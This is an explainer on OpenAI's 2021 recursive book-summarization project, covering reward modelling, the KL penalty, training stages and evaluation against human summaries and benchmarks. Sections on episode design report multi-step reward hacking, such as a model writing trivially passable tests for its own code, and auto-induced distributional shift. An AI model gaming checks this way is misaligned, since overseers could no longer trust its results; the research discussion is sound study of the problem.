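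## Training one model for every level of the tree

Wu and colleagues trained the summarizing model in rounds, since each improvement at the bottom of the tree gives labelers better material to judge higher up. A round had four steps:

1. A program cuts books into trees, and the best current model fills in the summaries.
2. The program picks one task from a tree.
3. A labeler either writes a demonstration for that task or compares two summaries written by the model.
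4. The researchers train the model on the new labels together with all the earlier ones.

The model first learned by imitating demonstrations, then went through many rounds of comparisons and reinforcement learning (RL). People could have written the lower-level summaries in step 1, but this would have cost far too much. For a comparison, the model usually picked each token at random according to its estimated probabilities, so that the two summaries would differ.

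At first, the researchers trained separate models for leaf tasks and for height 1. A single model trained on both worked better, so they used one model for all heights from then on. They don't explain why, but the tasks are very similar, so a lesson such as leaving out trivial details applies at every height. Sharing one model also helps the upper levels, where each label takes longer to collect. The researchers made an exception when building trees, where they could use an RL model for leaves and an imitation model for height 1 if those were the best models for each.

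They trained models of two sizes, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Turning comparisons into a score

The reward model starts out as a copy of the imitation model, with an extra output that produces a single number. Stiennon and colleagues give its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, which for one comparison is:

```
loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )
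```

Here x is the text to summarize, r is the reward model's score for a summary of it, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. Applying σ to the difference between two summaries' scores gives the predicted probability that a labeler will prefer the first summary.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69 percent chance that the labeler prefers A. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is 0.37. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

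This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Wu and colleagues shifted the scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero, which made scores easier to compare between runs. They also tried training the reward model to predict labelers' 1-to-7 ratings directly, and the resulting model was about as accurate.

### The charge for drifting

The reward that the summarizing model earns in RL is not just the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty:

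```
R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( P_RL(y given x) / P_BC(y given x) )
```

In this formula, y is the summary, P_RL is the probability that the model in training would write it, P_BC is the probability that the imitation model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when the model in training is much more likely than the imitation model to write the summary. Averaged over the summaries that the model in training writes, the penalty equals β times the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

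The penalty discourages the model from settling on one way of writing. It also keeps summaries similar to those the reward model has learned to score, because the reward model's ratings of unfamiliar text may be wrong. In a small experiment for OpenAI's earlier paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a model allowed to drift further earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

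Wu and colleagues used a β of 0.02 for most runs. The table shows how the choice of β can change which summary wins. All the scores and log ratios in it are invented.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Log of the probability ratio | 15 | 40 |
| Final reward if β is 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Final reward if β is 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Final reward if β is 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.50 |

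The reward model scores B higher, but with a β of 0.02 the model's total reward is higher for A. The log ratio of 40 is large because it adds up over the whole summary. If B is 100 tokens long, the new model gives each token a probability about 50 percent higher, on average, than the imitation model does. For A, the figure is about 16 percent.

Stiennon and colleagues had used a coefficient of 0.05 for Reddit posts. The two values are not directly comparable, because the reward models may use different scales. Summary length may also explain part of the difference, since the same drift per token adds up to a larger penalty in a 128-token summary than in a 48-token one. Wu and colleagues generally picked a coefficient that kept the drift within a range they thought reasonable, rather than deriving it from theory. They had tried 0.01 and 0.03 earlier in the project.

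### "[X] reflects"

Wu and colleagues considered starting each new round of RL from the best RL model so far, which could also have replaced the imitation model in the penalty. But they found that RL made the model's writing less varied in unhelpful ways. At one point, the model strongly favored summaries that opened with "[X] reflects".

If the penalty measures drift from a model that already has a habit, such as opening with "[X] reflects", repeating the habit adds almost no penalty, so the penalty cannot correct it. Wu and colleagues therefore started every RL run from the most recent imitation model and measured drift from that model too. This discards the previous RL run's changes to the summarizing model, but the reward model can still learn from the comparisons used for that run. They thought the problem needed more investigation.

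### No reward passes between tasks

In RL, an *episode* is the stretch of work over which training adds up rewards. In chess, it would normally be a whole game, so a model can be rewarded for sacrificing a piece if that leads to a win. In the book project, each summary was its own episode. Leaf summaries were the input to the composition task, but the reward for a leaf summary didn't depend on the quality of the summary above it.

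Wu and colleagues say they trained the model on individual tasks because their labels were for individual tasks. There is also a safety argument for this choice, which they do not make. Labelers did not check higher-level summaries against the book. If the model were also rewarded for leaf summaries that led to highly rated higher-level summaries, it could earn more by making the leaf summaries easy to summarize, perhaps by dropping a confusing subplot. The higher-level summary would then match its input very well but describe the book less accurately.

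In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this kind of problem *multi-step reward hacking*. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, which also credits the first step with the reward from the second, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. When the researchers trained each step only on its own reward, the model earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. Training this way removes the incentive for an early step to set up an undeserved reward later, but a single summary can still mislead the labeler who reads it.

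Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with separate rewards will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. Suppose a leaf summary mentions a locked drawer that turns out to matter 200 pages later. The labeler may mark the summary down for including a detail that seems trivial, and no later reward makes up for this. Farquhar and colleagues suggest having the overseer reward steps that look useful for what comes next. The guidelines for book summaries did this to a small extent by asking for clear pronouns and a smooth continuation, which help whoever works on the next level.

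Researchers still disagree about how to divide the reward. Several recent systems read a long document in chunks, keep notes, and answer a question at the end. *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (2026) gives every step in a run the same reward, based on the final answer. According to *InfoMem* (2026), this reward alone can't distinguish between two runs that reach the same correct answer with notes of very different quality. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) combines a local reward for the notes on each chunk with a reward for questions that span several chunks.

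*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent method closest to the 2021 design. One model splits a task, gives the parts to copies of itself, and scores each copy's work separately. Before a copy starts, the model writes a list of weighted criteria for its part, so it cannot adjust the criteria to fit the result. But the method rewards the decision to hand over a part according to whether the whole task succeeds. It beat strong earlier methods by an average of 5.4 points on one benchmark and 13.1 on another, on tasks whose results a program or a judge can verify. Passing reward down the tree would be riskier for a novel's summary, which has no such check.

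### A model that changes its own inputs

At every level above the leaves, the model summarizes its own earlier summaries, so changing how it summarizes passages also changes its input at height 1. Suppose the model used to describe conversations line by line, and a round of training teaches it to state only their outcome. The next height-1 task will join a dozen summaries of a kind the model never had as input during training.

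Wu and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*. The term comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), where it means a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. The paper's main example is a news recommender that predicts what readers will click. It can become more accurate by predicting better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

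The shift isn't always harmful, and Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner rewarded only for its present step has no incentive to cause it, because the benefits come later. Separate episodes therefore gave the book model no incentive to manipulate its future inputs. This protection is easy to lose, since the incentive could return when Krueger and colleagues added an outer process that repeatedly copied the best-performing learners. In the book project, people chose which model would build the next set of trees, which is a much weaker form of such selection.

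The shift happens even without an incentive. After every round, the model's inputs above the leaves differ from those in its training data. The effect is worse later in the book, and especially higher in the tree, where each input has passed through more summaries. Wu and colleagues did not measure the effect systematically, but more training on leaf tasks generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1, so better inputs seem to have helped more than the shift hurt.

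### Starting with the opening pages

Wu and colleagues chose the order of training to address this problem. Collecting labels for the top of the tree makes little sense while the summaries beneath it are still changing a lot, so they trained in three stages.

| Stage | Tasks that labelers worked on | What the model practiced during RL |
|---|---|---|
| First leaves | The 10 to 13 leaf tasks under a book's first composition task | Those leaf tasks in order, with its own summaries as previous context |
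| First subtree | The same leaf tasks and the composition task above them | The leaf tasks in order, then the composition task, using the summaries it had just written |
| Full tree | A random task at a randomly chosen depth | Several consecutive tasks at one depth, then the task that joins their summaries |

The opening of a book is convenient because the first leaf task has no previous context and the first composition task needs only about a dozen summaries. For much of the project, the researchers didn't have to build whole trees. They moved to the next stage when they judged the model good enough at the current one, and they describe these decisions as ad hoc.

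In the full-tree stage, choosing a depth before choosing a task made the upper levels much more common in the training data. Picking evenly from all tasks would select the final task less than once in 200 times.

In 2021, the model had to learn to summarize a 450-word passage well. Today's models need less training on the leaf tasks. For a recent recursive system in which the model writes its own code to split the input, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model only in the top-level role. They reasoned that the calls at the bottom were ordinary requests, and that the hard part was learning when and how to make them.

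### Demonstrations or comparisons

RL on comparisons had looked good in the Reddit project, but the test was not quite fair to imitation. The imitation models learned from Reddit users' summaries, many of which were poor, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equal number of good demonstrations. In a fairer test, Wu and colleagues had the same trained labelers write the demonstrations and make the comparisons, and measured how much each kind of label improved a model with 6 billion parameters.

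They trained imitation models on about a quarter, half and all of roughly 20,000 demonstrations. For each of the two models trained on fewer demonstrations, they then added about as many comparisons as it had demonstrations, trained a reward model, and did one round of RL. All the tasks were first leaves, which kept the cost of evaluation down. The hours in the table are calculated from the average labeling times, 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and 1.8 minutes for a comparison.

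| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Approximate labeler hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 1,080 | Baseline for the smaller test |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 690 | About as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 | None | 2,170 | Baseline for the larger test |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,380 | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

The gains from imitation shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. After the first 5,000 demonstrations, another 5,000 helped about as much as 5,000 comparisons, but after 10,000, comparisons helped considerably more. This is surprising, because a comparison contains far less information than a written summary. But a comparison judges the current model's own summaries, including their mistakes, while another demonstration may mostly repeat what the model has already learned.

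In both tests, the mixture also took 36 percent less labeler time, so comparisons were more efficient even when they were no better per label. The results favor collecting demonstrations first and switching to comparisons once the model writes passable summaries. They don't support skipping demonstrations, because every RL model started from an imitation model.

The hours don't include computation, and RL can require a lot of it. Stiennon and colleagues used the equivalent of about 320 days on one GPU to train their model with 6.7 billion parameters. The experiment also covered only one model size and the easiest level of the tree. Labels are noisier higher up, so the advantage of comparisons could be smaller there.

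### A small part of the tree was enough

The first subtree contains 11 to 14 tasks and covers about the first 5,000 words of a book. In an average training book, that is roughly 5 percent of the text and 6 percent of the tasks. Yet in Wu and colleagues' tests on whole books, a model trained only on first subtrees did about as well as one trained on the full tree.

The first-subtree model wasn't trained on passages from the middle of a novel, or on any task above height 1. It could still do these tasks because they closely resemble its training tasks. A height-2 task, like a height-1 task, is to write a short summary of a series of summaries, in the same format. This result suggests that people can supervise a deep tree of tasks without labeling every level.

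Lyu and colleagues cite similar evidence from 2026 work on Recursive Agent Optimization, a method for training models that delegate to copies of themselves. In that work, models trained with shallow trees also worked in deeper ones.

The full-tree models, however, had all the first-subtree labels and more, so they should have done better, and Wu and colleagues were disappointed with them. The last full-tree model with 175 billion parameters was noticeably worse than the one before it, despite having more data. The researchers had noticed the decline in ratings of individual tasks before they ran the whole-book evaluation, and had already committed to using the earlier model for their other results. They included the worse one for completeness.

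### Why more training did not help

Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons why training on the full tree was no better than training on the first subtree, and why the largest model then got worse. Most of these reasons fit the lack of improvement better than the decline.

The last model got lower ratings at every height of the tree, including the leaves, and noisy labels don't easily explain this. Labelers disagreed more when inputs were incoherent, so labels from the upper levels may have taught the model little, but that should mainly have hurt the upper levels.

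Noise could still have reached the leaves through the shared model. The researchers first guessed that the imitation model or the reward model had deteriorated, but when they checked both on lower-level tasks, they found no significant decline compared with versions trained only on first-subtree data. This makes their guess less likely and suggests that the problem arose during RL. The reward model could still be partly at fault, since it might score existing summaries accurately but score the new kinds of summaries that RL produces inaccurately.

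The mix of tasks during RL may also explain why the best full-tree model was only about as good on whole books as the best first-subtree model. Leaf tasks make up about 90 percent of an average tree but only about a third of the tasks in full-tree RL, so a model might get better at higher-level tasks while getting worse at leaf tasks. The best full-tree model did show this pattern, doing better than the best first-subtree model on higher-level tasks and worse on lower-level ones.

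That tradeoff could explain why the full tree brought no overall gain, but it is a poor explanation for the last model, which got worse at every level. Wu and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely for that reason, though they allow that the model may have improved at the upper tasks but received lower ratings because its inputs had changed. In later work, Lyu and colleagues give each depth equal weight in training, however many tasks it contains, and still get good results. This is only weak evidence that the mix alone was not the cause, because their tasks are very different from summarizing novels.

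Poor settings could have produced a bad run, but this is harder to assess because there is no direct evidence for or against it. The researchers did little tuning of the largest models because of the compute required, and they chose the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the model, only very roughly. They also could not rule out a bug in the training code or chance differences between RL runs. Repeating the last run a few times would have tested for chance, but each repeat takes a lot of compute at this size.

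Distributional shift probably also made full-tree training harder. During RL on the first subtree, the model read only text from the book and summaries it had just written. In the full-tree stage, the program prepared the trees in advance, using the model from the start of the run and sometimes older ones. Tasks in the middle of the tree therefore used summaries that the current model might no longer write. However, this difference doesn't obviously explain why one full-tree model was worse than the previous one.

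Wu and colleagues suggest generating the trees during training, or training the reward model at the same time as the summarizing model. Training on larger parts of a tree would make the inputs more like those the model receives in use, but the same amount of computing would cover fewer trees. The model would also have more time to drift toward summaries that the reward model had not been trained to score.

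## Rating whole-book summaries against human ones

The labelers who trained the model never had to read a whole book. To test how well this training had worked, Wu and colleagues paid people to read 40 books in full and rate the model's summaries of them. The books were the most popular ones published in 2020, according to the reader-review website Goodreads. They were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data and were not among the project's own training books. Thirty-four were fiction, mostly fantasy, thrillers and contemporary novels.

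### How the test worked

Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary of it. Reading and summarizing took about 13 hours per person for each book, or more than 1,000 hours in total. Each labeler then rated the other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7.

At each of the two model sizes, the researchers tested three models: one trained only by imitation, one trained with RL on first subtrees and one trained with RL on the full tree. Each RL model wrote three summaries of every book from different sets of cuts, so that one unusually good or bad set would matter less. Each imitation model wrote nine, three at each of three settings. Labelers therefore rated roughly 30 model summaries of each book, which made good use of the time they had spent reading it.

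When two labelers compared the same model summaries, they agreed on which was better nearly 80 percent of the time. This was similar to the agreement on Reddit posts in the earlier project, and guessing would give about 50 percent. The figure measures only agreement on order, so two labelers count as agreeing even if one gives scores of 5 and 4 and the other gives 3 and 2. Some of the pairs were probably also easy to rank, since the weakest and strongest models differed a lot. The figure therefore supports the ranking of the models more than any particular score, and it does not cover comparisons between model and human summaries.

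### How the models scored

The best 175-billion-parameter model got a 6 for over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for over 15 percent. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, and OpenAI described a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, however, the model's summaries were far worse than the human ones.

The results section gives the 5 percent result as a share of summaries, while the abstract says the model matched human quality for about 5 percent of books. These figures differ because the model wrote three summaries of each of the 40 books. "Over 5 percent" of 120 summaries is at least seven. Seven summaries would come from three to seven books, or 7.5 to 17.5 percent of the books, whereas 5 percent of the books would be only two. The results section is more precise, and its figure means that a summary picked at random had about a 1 in 20 chance of scoring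 6. Someone who could generate three summaries and recognize the best would do somewhat better, but recognizing it would require knowing the book.

The RL models clearly beat the imitation model at the larger size, but the improvement was less at the smaller size. The RL models had learned from many more labels, so this result alone does not show that RL makes better use of each label. The separate experiment on first leaves is better evidence for that.

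Wu and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by averaging the ratings for each book and then measuring how much these averages varied between books. Treating every rating as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were, because a confusing book can lower the scores of all its summaries.

### What the scores look like in practice

The paper prints one sample summary from the large first-subtree model for each overall score from 2 to 6. To choose each sample, the researchers randomly picked a book for which the model had written a summary with that score. They printed that summary next to a random one from the large imitation model and the better of the two human summaries.

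| Book | RL model, overall | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Abstraction | Imitation model, overall | Better human summary, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dear Edward* | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| *Big Summer* | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
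| *In an Instant* | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

*Dear Edward* is about a boy, the only survivor of a plane crash. The RL model's summary follows him from the crash to his aunt and uncle's home, through an unexpected inheritance and finally to the crash site. It is short and easy to follow, but it leaves out the half of the novel set on the plane. It also describes Edward receiving a letter about the money from a man who, according to the human summary, was one of the passengers. The labelers still gave it a 6 for accuracy, so a 6 does not mean a summary is free of mistakes.

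The summary of *Big Summer*, a murder mystery, names the right killer and includes the old exam scandal behind the crime. But it stops while the killer is pointing a gun, before the heroine overpowers her, and it leaves out that the victim's marriage was a ruse to save her father's business.

The RL model did much worse on *In an Instant*. Its summary never mentions the central character, Finn, a girl who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. It says that the crash killed her best friend, Mo, who then appears at a wedding two paragraphs later. It also puts Finn's brother in the wrong family. Someone who had not read the book could notice the contradiction about Mo, but could not tell that the main character was missing.

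The good and bad summaries differ mainly in whether they keep track of the central character and what happens to them. Missing subplots matter much less. Abstraction, which the guidelines encouraged higher up the tree, hardly separates the good from the bad, because a summary can describe larger themes and still be about the wrong person. The bad summary of *In an Instant* scored 4.5 for abstraction, the same as the good summary of *Dear Edward* and higher than the human summary of *In an Instant*, which scored 3.0.

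The imitation model's summary of *Dear Edward* says that Edward survived a plane crash, then repeats a sentence about why he is famous until the summary ends. The repeated sentence is reasonably accurate, but the summary contains almost nothing else and got the lowest possible overall score. The researchers had set the model to always choose the most likely next token, which can make such loops more common. This was an extreme case, since the large imitation model did about equally well on average at all three sampling settings.

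### Why nonfiction scored higher

Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, including Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* and Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*. When Wu and colleagues ranked all 40 books by the average rating of their model summaries, these six came 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th. *Caste*, the only book that labelers said had no plot, came second.

Six books picked at random from the 40 would do this well only about once in 40,000 tries, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The reason is less certain, and the researchers did not consider this strong evidence. They think fiction is harder because the model confuses characters, misses the rules of invented worlds and loses track of scene changes. These problems are less common in histories and memoirs. A memoir usually has one main character, who is also the narrator, and nonfiction authors often state the main point outright.

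There are other possible reasons. GPT-3's training data could not have included *A Promised Land*, but it included a great deal about Obama, which would help the model choose the important events. Different pairs of labelers also read different books, and a generous pair would raise a book's rank. Six books are too few to tell which of these explanations is right.

Either way, the overall average depends on the choice of books. The same model would probably have scored better on a test with more histories and memoirs.

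### Why whole books scored lower than the steps

Whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than any of the individual tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the final summary contains the errors from every level below it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each level got 90 percent of its statements right and never corrected an earlier mistake, only about 66 percent would be right after the four levels of an average tree. Real errors accumulate less regularly.

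The lower scores also reflect a stricter standard. Labelers compared each summary with the book instead of the model's direct input, so they could catch errors that labelers had missed during training.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret exactly, though, because people may use a seven-point scale differently for a 450-word passage than for a 400-page novel. A novel has far more that a summary could leave out.

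### How far to trust the ratings

The best feature of the test is that the raters had read the books, so they could notice when a fluent summary left out the main character. The books were also new, which meant the model could not rely on having seen them or summaries of them.

But reading a whole book takes a long time, so each book had only two raters. In the samples, scores for the model summaries are multiples of one half, which fits an average of two ratings. Scores for the human summaries are multiples of one third, which suggests three ratings each, even though only one person besides the summary's author had read the book for the test. Perhaps the same labeler rated a summary more than once. Wu and colleagues do not explain this, and repeated ratings from one person would be weak evidence of what other readers would think.

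Each rater had also just written a summary of the same book, which was useful preparation because they had already thought about what mattered. But it could also have made them prefer summaries that chose the same events as their own. The other labeler had followed the same guidelines and was more likely than the model to make similar choices, so this preference could have raised the human scores.

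Raters may also have been able to tell which summary a person wrote. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers who saw one expert summary and three from models picked out the expert's summary 64 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The 2021 model's summaries were much clumsier, so they were probably easier to recognize. Knowing how a text was written can change people's opinions of it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), the share of readers who preferred research abstracts written by a person and edited by a model rose from 45 percent to 55 percent among those who knew how each abstract had been written.

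Bias is unlikely to account for the whole difference between the model and the human writers in 2021. The worst model summaries have obvious errors, and no reasonable rater would score them as high as the human ones. Bias matters more for the claim that a few model summaries reached human quality, because that claim depends on the difference between a score of 5 and a score of 6.

Another weakness favored the imitation models, the baseline against which RL was compared. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each token. Wu and colleagues tried three temperatures on the 40 test books and reported the best result for each imitation model, because testing temperatures on other whole books would have cost too much. Choosing a setting on the test itself tends to make a model look better than it is. They acknowledged this and said they would rather overstate the baseline than understate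 it. The true advantage of RL may therefore be slightly larger than reported, though the choice of temperature made little difference for the large imitation model.

The published examples show what the model could do, but they are less representative than the ratings. For *A Promised Land*, the paper prints the best of six RL summaries, the best of nine imitation summaries and the better of two human summaries. This favors both models over the human writers, because the best of a larger set tends to be better. The five samples in the table above give equal space to every score from 2 to 6, although a 6 was rare.

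### Human and model summaries in 2026

Models have improved greatly since 2021, but none of the 2026 studies described here repeats the test on whole books. The closest, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), compared human summaries with those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The texts were Chinese novels, scientific papers, news articles, recorded talks and European Union laws. Three raters judged six summaries of each text without being told who or what had written them.

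Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66 and 90 percent of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, which roughly correspond to coverage and accuracy in the 2021 guidelines. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries for coherence. This is a change from 2021, when Wu and colleagues listed poor coherence among their model's main limitations and said its summaries often read like lists of events.

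The evidence on novels is weaker than it first appears. It comes from the dataset in *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024), which consists of runs of consecutive chapters, from about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens long. Even the longest, which are comparable in size to a novel, are excerpts. The "human" summaries were made by people working with models, so a win for them reflects what people can do with a model's help. Models first wrote a synopsis of each chapter. Human annotators then chose the important events, merged them and rewrote the result in their own words, asking a model to find the original passage when two synopses conflicted. Their work was very similar to what labelers did in the upper levels of the 2021 tree, except that the annotators could check the source.

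Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by having people write new summaries without AI tools. On the novel excerpts, the human lead grew from 0.40 to 0.45 points in informativeness and from 0.34 to 0.38 in faithfulness. This supports the main result, but there were only 24 new summaries for each kind of text. The writers also had at most 120 minutes per summary, which is enough for a short excerpt but not for a careful reading of 128,000 tokens.

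The study had three raters judge each of 300 novel excerpts, for a total of 900 judgments. Excerpts in the dataset average about 52,000 tokens. The raters had the source text in front of them, but it seems unlikely that all of them read it as closely as the 2021 labelers read their books.

There is some evidence that longer texts favor human summarizers. When Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers by length and used models as judges, humans led in informativeness by 0.18 points on the shortest third and 0.54 on the longest. In coherence, models led slightly on short papers, but humans led on long ones. Extending this trend to novels would be a guess, because even a long paper is much shorter than a novel and has a very different structure.

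In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 whole novels with summaries from nine models. They used another model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. The human summaries skipped 22 percent of chapters, GPT-5.4's skipped 17 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's skipped 24 percent. Those from some smaller models skipped more than 40 percent. The models' figures are averages over four prompts, two of which gave the model only the title and author.

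Most of the models' summaries focused more on the ends of novels than the human-written ones did, especially when the models had the full text. In 2021, by contrast, labelers had noticed too much focus on earlier material. But no one in the later study rated the quality of the summaries. A summary can mention every chapter and still get the plot wrong, and some readers may want more about the ending.

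*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) used models to score summaries of 25 well-known books, comparing those written from the full text with those written from memory. It therefore cannot show whether people who have read a book would prefer a model's summary to a human one.

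## Benchmark scores and books the model already knows

Automatic benchmarks are much cheaper than paying people to read 40 books, and they let other researchers test their own systems on the same texts. Wu and colleagues used two, BookSum and NarrativeQA. Both consist of stories that people had already summarized online, so a good score may partly reflect what GPT-3 had learned about those stories in pretraining.

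### What BookSum measures

*BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) pairs novels, plays and stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, with summaries from online study guides. The books average over 110,000 words and their summaries about 1,170 tokens. It also includes summaries of chapters and paragraphs, but Wu and colleagues used only the whole books, 46 of which are in the test set.

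ROUGE automatically scores each new summary out of 100 by comparing it with the study guide's summary, called the *reference*. Of its several versions, ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. A summary scores well only if it contains much of the reference's wording and not much else. Stiennon and colleagues had also tried ROUGE on Reddit posts.

ROUGE is a poor test of whether a summary is right. "Tybalt kills Mercutio" and "Mercutio kills Tybalt" contain the same three words, so ROUGE-1 treats them as a perfect match, though only the first happens in *Romeo and Juliet*. ROUGE also penalizes good summaries that use different words. Kryściński and colleagues found that study guides on the same book covered the same content but had few words in common, so one good human summary could score badly against another.

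BERTScore is meant to compare meaning instead. A language model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its sentence. BERTScore then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities, which range from −1 to 1. "Doctor" gets credit for matching "physician," but a sentence about the wrong brother can still score very high against one about the right brother.

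Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore uses the text of the book. If a summary mentions an event that the study guide leaves out, the scores cannot show whether the event happens in the book or was invented. Kryściński and colleagues thought ROUGE was inadequate for these summaries and that BERTScore might not suit them either. They included BERTScore partly to draw attention to the problem. They also hired people to rate summaries, but for whole-book summaries these judges rated only fluency and coherence, because checking relevance and accuracy would have meant reading the books.

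*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to assess literary quality, continues the criticism by citing earlier findings that ROUGE and BERTScore match human judgments of narratives poorly. Researchers still use BookSum, and *NexusSum* (2025) included it among four test sets.

### The 2021 scores

Wu and colleagues compared their models with baselines from the BookSum project. One baseline was the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an earlier language model from Google. Another, BertExt, is *extractive*, meaning that it selects sentences from the text instead of writing new ones.

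| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive oracle | 46.62 | 9.17 | 0.082 |
| 175B model, first subtree | 43.19 | 10.63 | 0.178 |
| 175B model, full tree | 41.51 | 10.46 | 0.182 |
| T5, trained on BookSum | 39.46 | 7.69 | 0.060 |
| 6B model, full tree | 36.79 | 7.22 | 0.125 |
| BertExt | 36.71 | 6.16 | 0.028 |

The extractive oracle picks the sentences from the book that best match the reference summary. It needs that summary to work, so it is not a usable system, but it gives a rough idea of how well copying could do. The first-subtree model came within 3.5 points of it on ROUGE-1, passed it on ROUGE-2 and had more than twice its BERTScore. Wu and colleagues took the BERTScore result as evidence that extraction works poorly for novels, because a single sentence in a novel tends to describe something very small.

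The researchers computed these scores on the depth-1 summaries, the ones just below the top of the tree, joined into one text. They did not use the final summaries because those have at most 384 tokens, and ROUGE penalizes a text that is much shorter than the reference. Even if every word matched, a 384-token summary could score only about 50 on ROUGE-1 against a reference of average length, and a 192-token summary only about 28. The joined texts averaged 806 tokens for the first-subtree model, which raises the limit to about 82.

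This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the last step of the method. The benchmark scores are for a series of partial summaries, whereas the people who had read the 40 books rated the single final summary.

Length can also affect BERTScore, because longer summaries tend to score lower. Wu and colleagues estimated what their models would have scored at the average reference length. The estimates were 0.174 for both 175B models and 0.123 for the 6B model, so length does not explain their lead over the baselines.

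The baselines were also weak. Models at the time could not process a whole book at once, so Kryściński and colleagues had T5 summarize each paragraph separately. They then ranked these summaries by the model's confidence and joined the top ones. This method does not relate paragraphs to one another, and they described it as groundwork for better methods. A later version of their paper gives T5 slightly higher scores, 39.87 on ROUGE-1 and 0.074 on BERTScore, but the order of the systems stays the same.

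The BookSum results support the claim that recursive summarization worked better than the published alternatives. They provide little evidence about the value of human feedback, because the comparison has no 175B model trained only by imitation. Model size clearly mattered, since the 6B model scored lower than T5 on ROUGE-1 despite having the same tree and kind of training as the 175B model.

### Answering questions from a summary

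NarrativeQA tests whether a system can answer questions about a long story. According to *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017), the dataset's creators collected nearly 1,600 stories and asked online workers to write questions and answers using only a human-written summary of each one. This produced about 30 questions per story. *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021) reports that the stories are split roughly equally between books and movie scripts and average 62,000 words.

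The test has an easier version, in which a system answers questions from the Wikipedia summary, and a harder one, in which it has to use the full story. Wu and colleagues did the harder version in two steps. Their model summarized the story, and then UnifiedQA, a separate question-answering model with 3 billion parameters, answered the questions using only that summary.

The idea is sensible, since a summary that gets the plot wrong will produce wrong answers. It also suits a summarizer unusually well, because the questions are about things another summary writer thought worth including. A good summary has a fair chance of covering them. A test on random details from the book would be much harder.

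The main measure is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest run of words that two answers share in the same order, allowing gaps.

| Input to the question-answering model, or earlier system | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Depth-1 summaries, 175B full tree | 21.03 |
| Depth-1 summaries, 175B first subtree | 21.55 |
| Final summary, 175B full tree | 18.47 |
| Depth-1 summaries, 6B full tree | 17.01 |
| ReadTwice (2021) | 23.3 |
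| Retriever and reader (2020) | 32.0 |

OpenAI at first claimed a state-of-the-art result. After learning of earlier work with better scores, OpenAI changed the claim in its post to "competitive" and explained the change in a footnote. The paper's results section also uses "competitive," but the abstract still has the old claim.

The best earlier system searches the story for passages relevant to each question and uses them to answer it. It beat the summary method by a wide margin on three of the four measures and narrowly on the fourth, METEOR (11.1 to 10.52), with roughly a hundredth as many parameters.

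With the summary method, the model processes the book once and can then answer 30 questions from a short text, whereas the question-answering model alone would have to go through the book for each question. A person can also trace a wrong answer back through the tree of summaries. But the method cannot answer questions about anything the summary omits.

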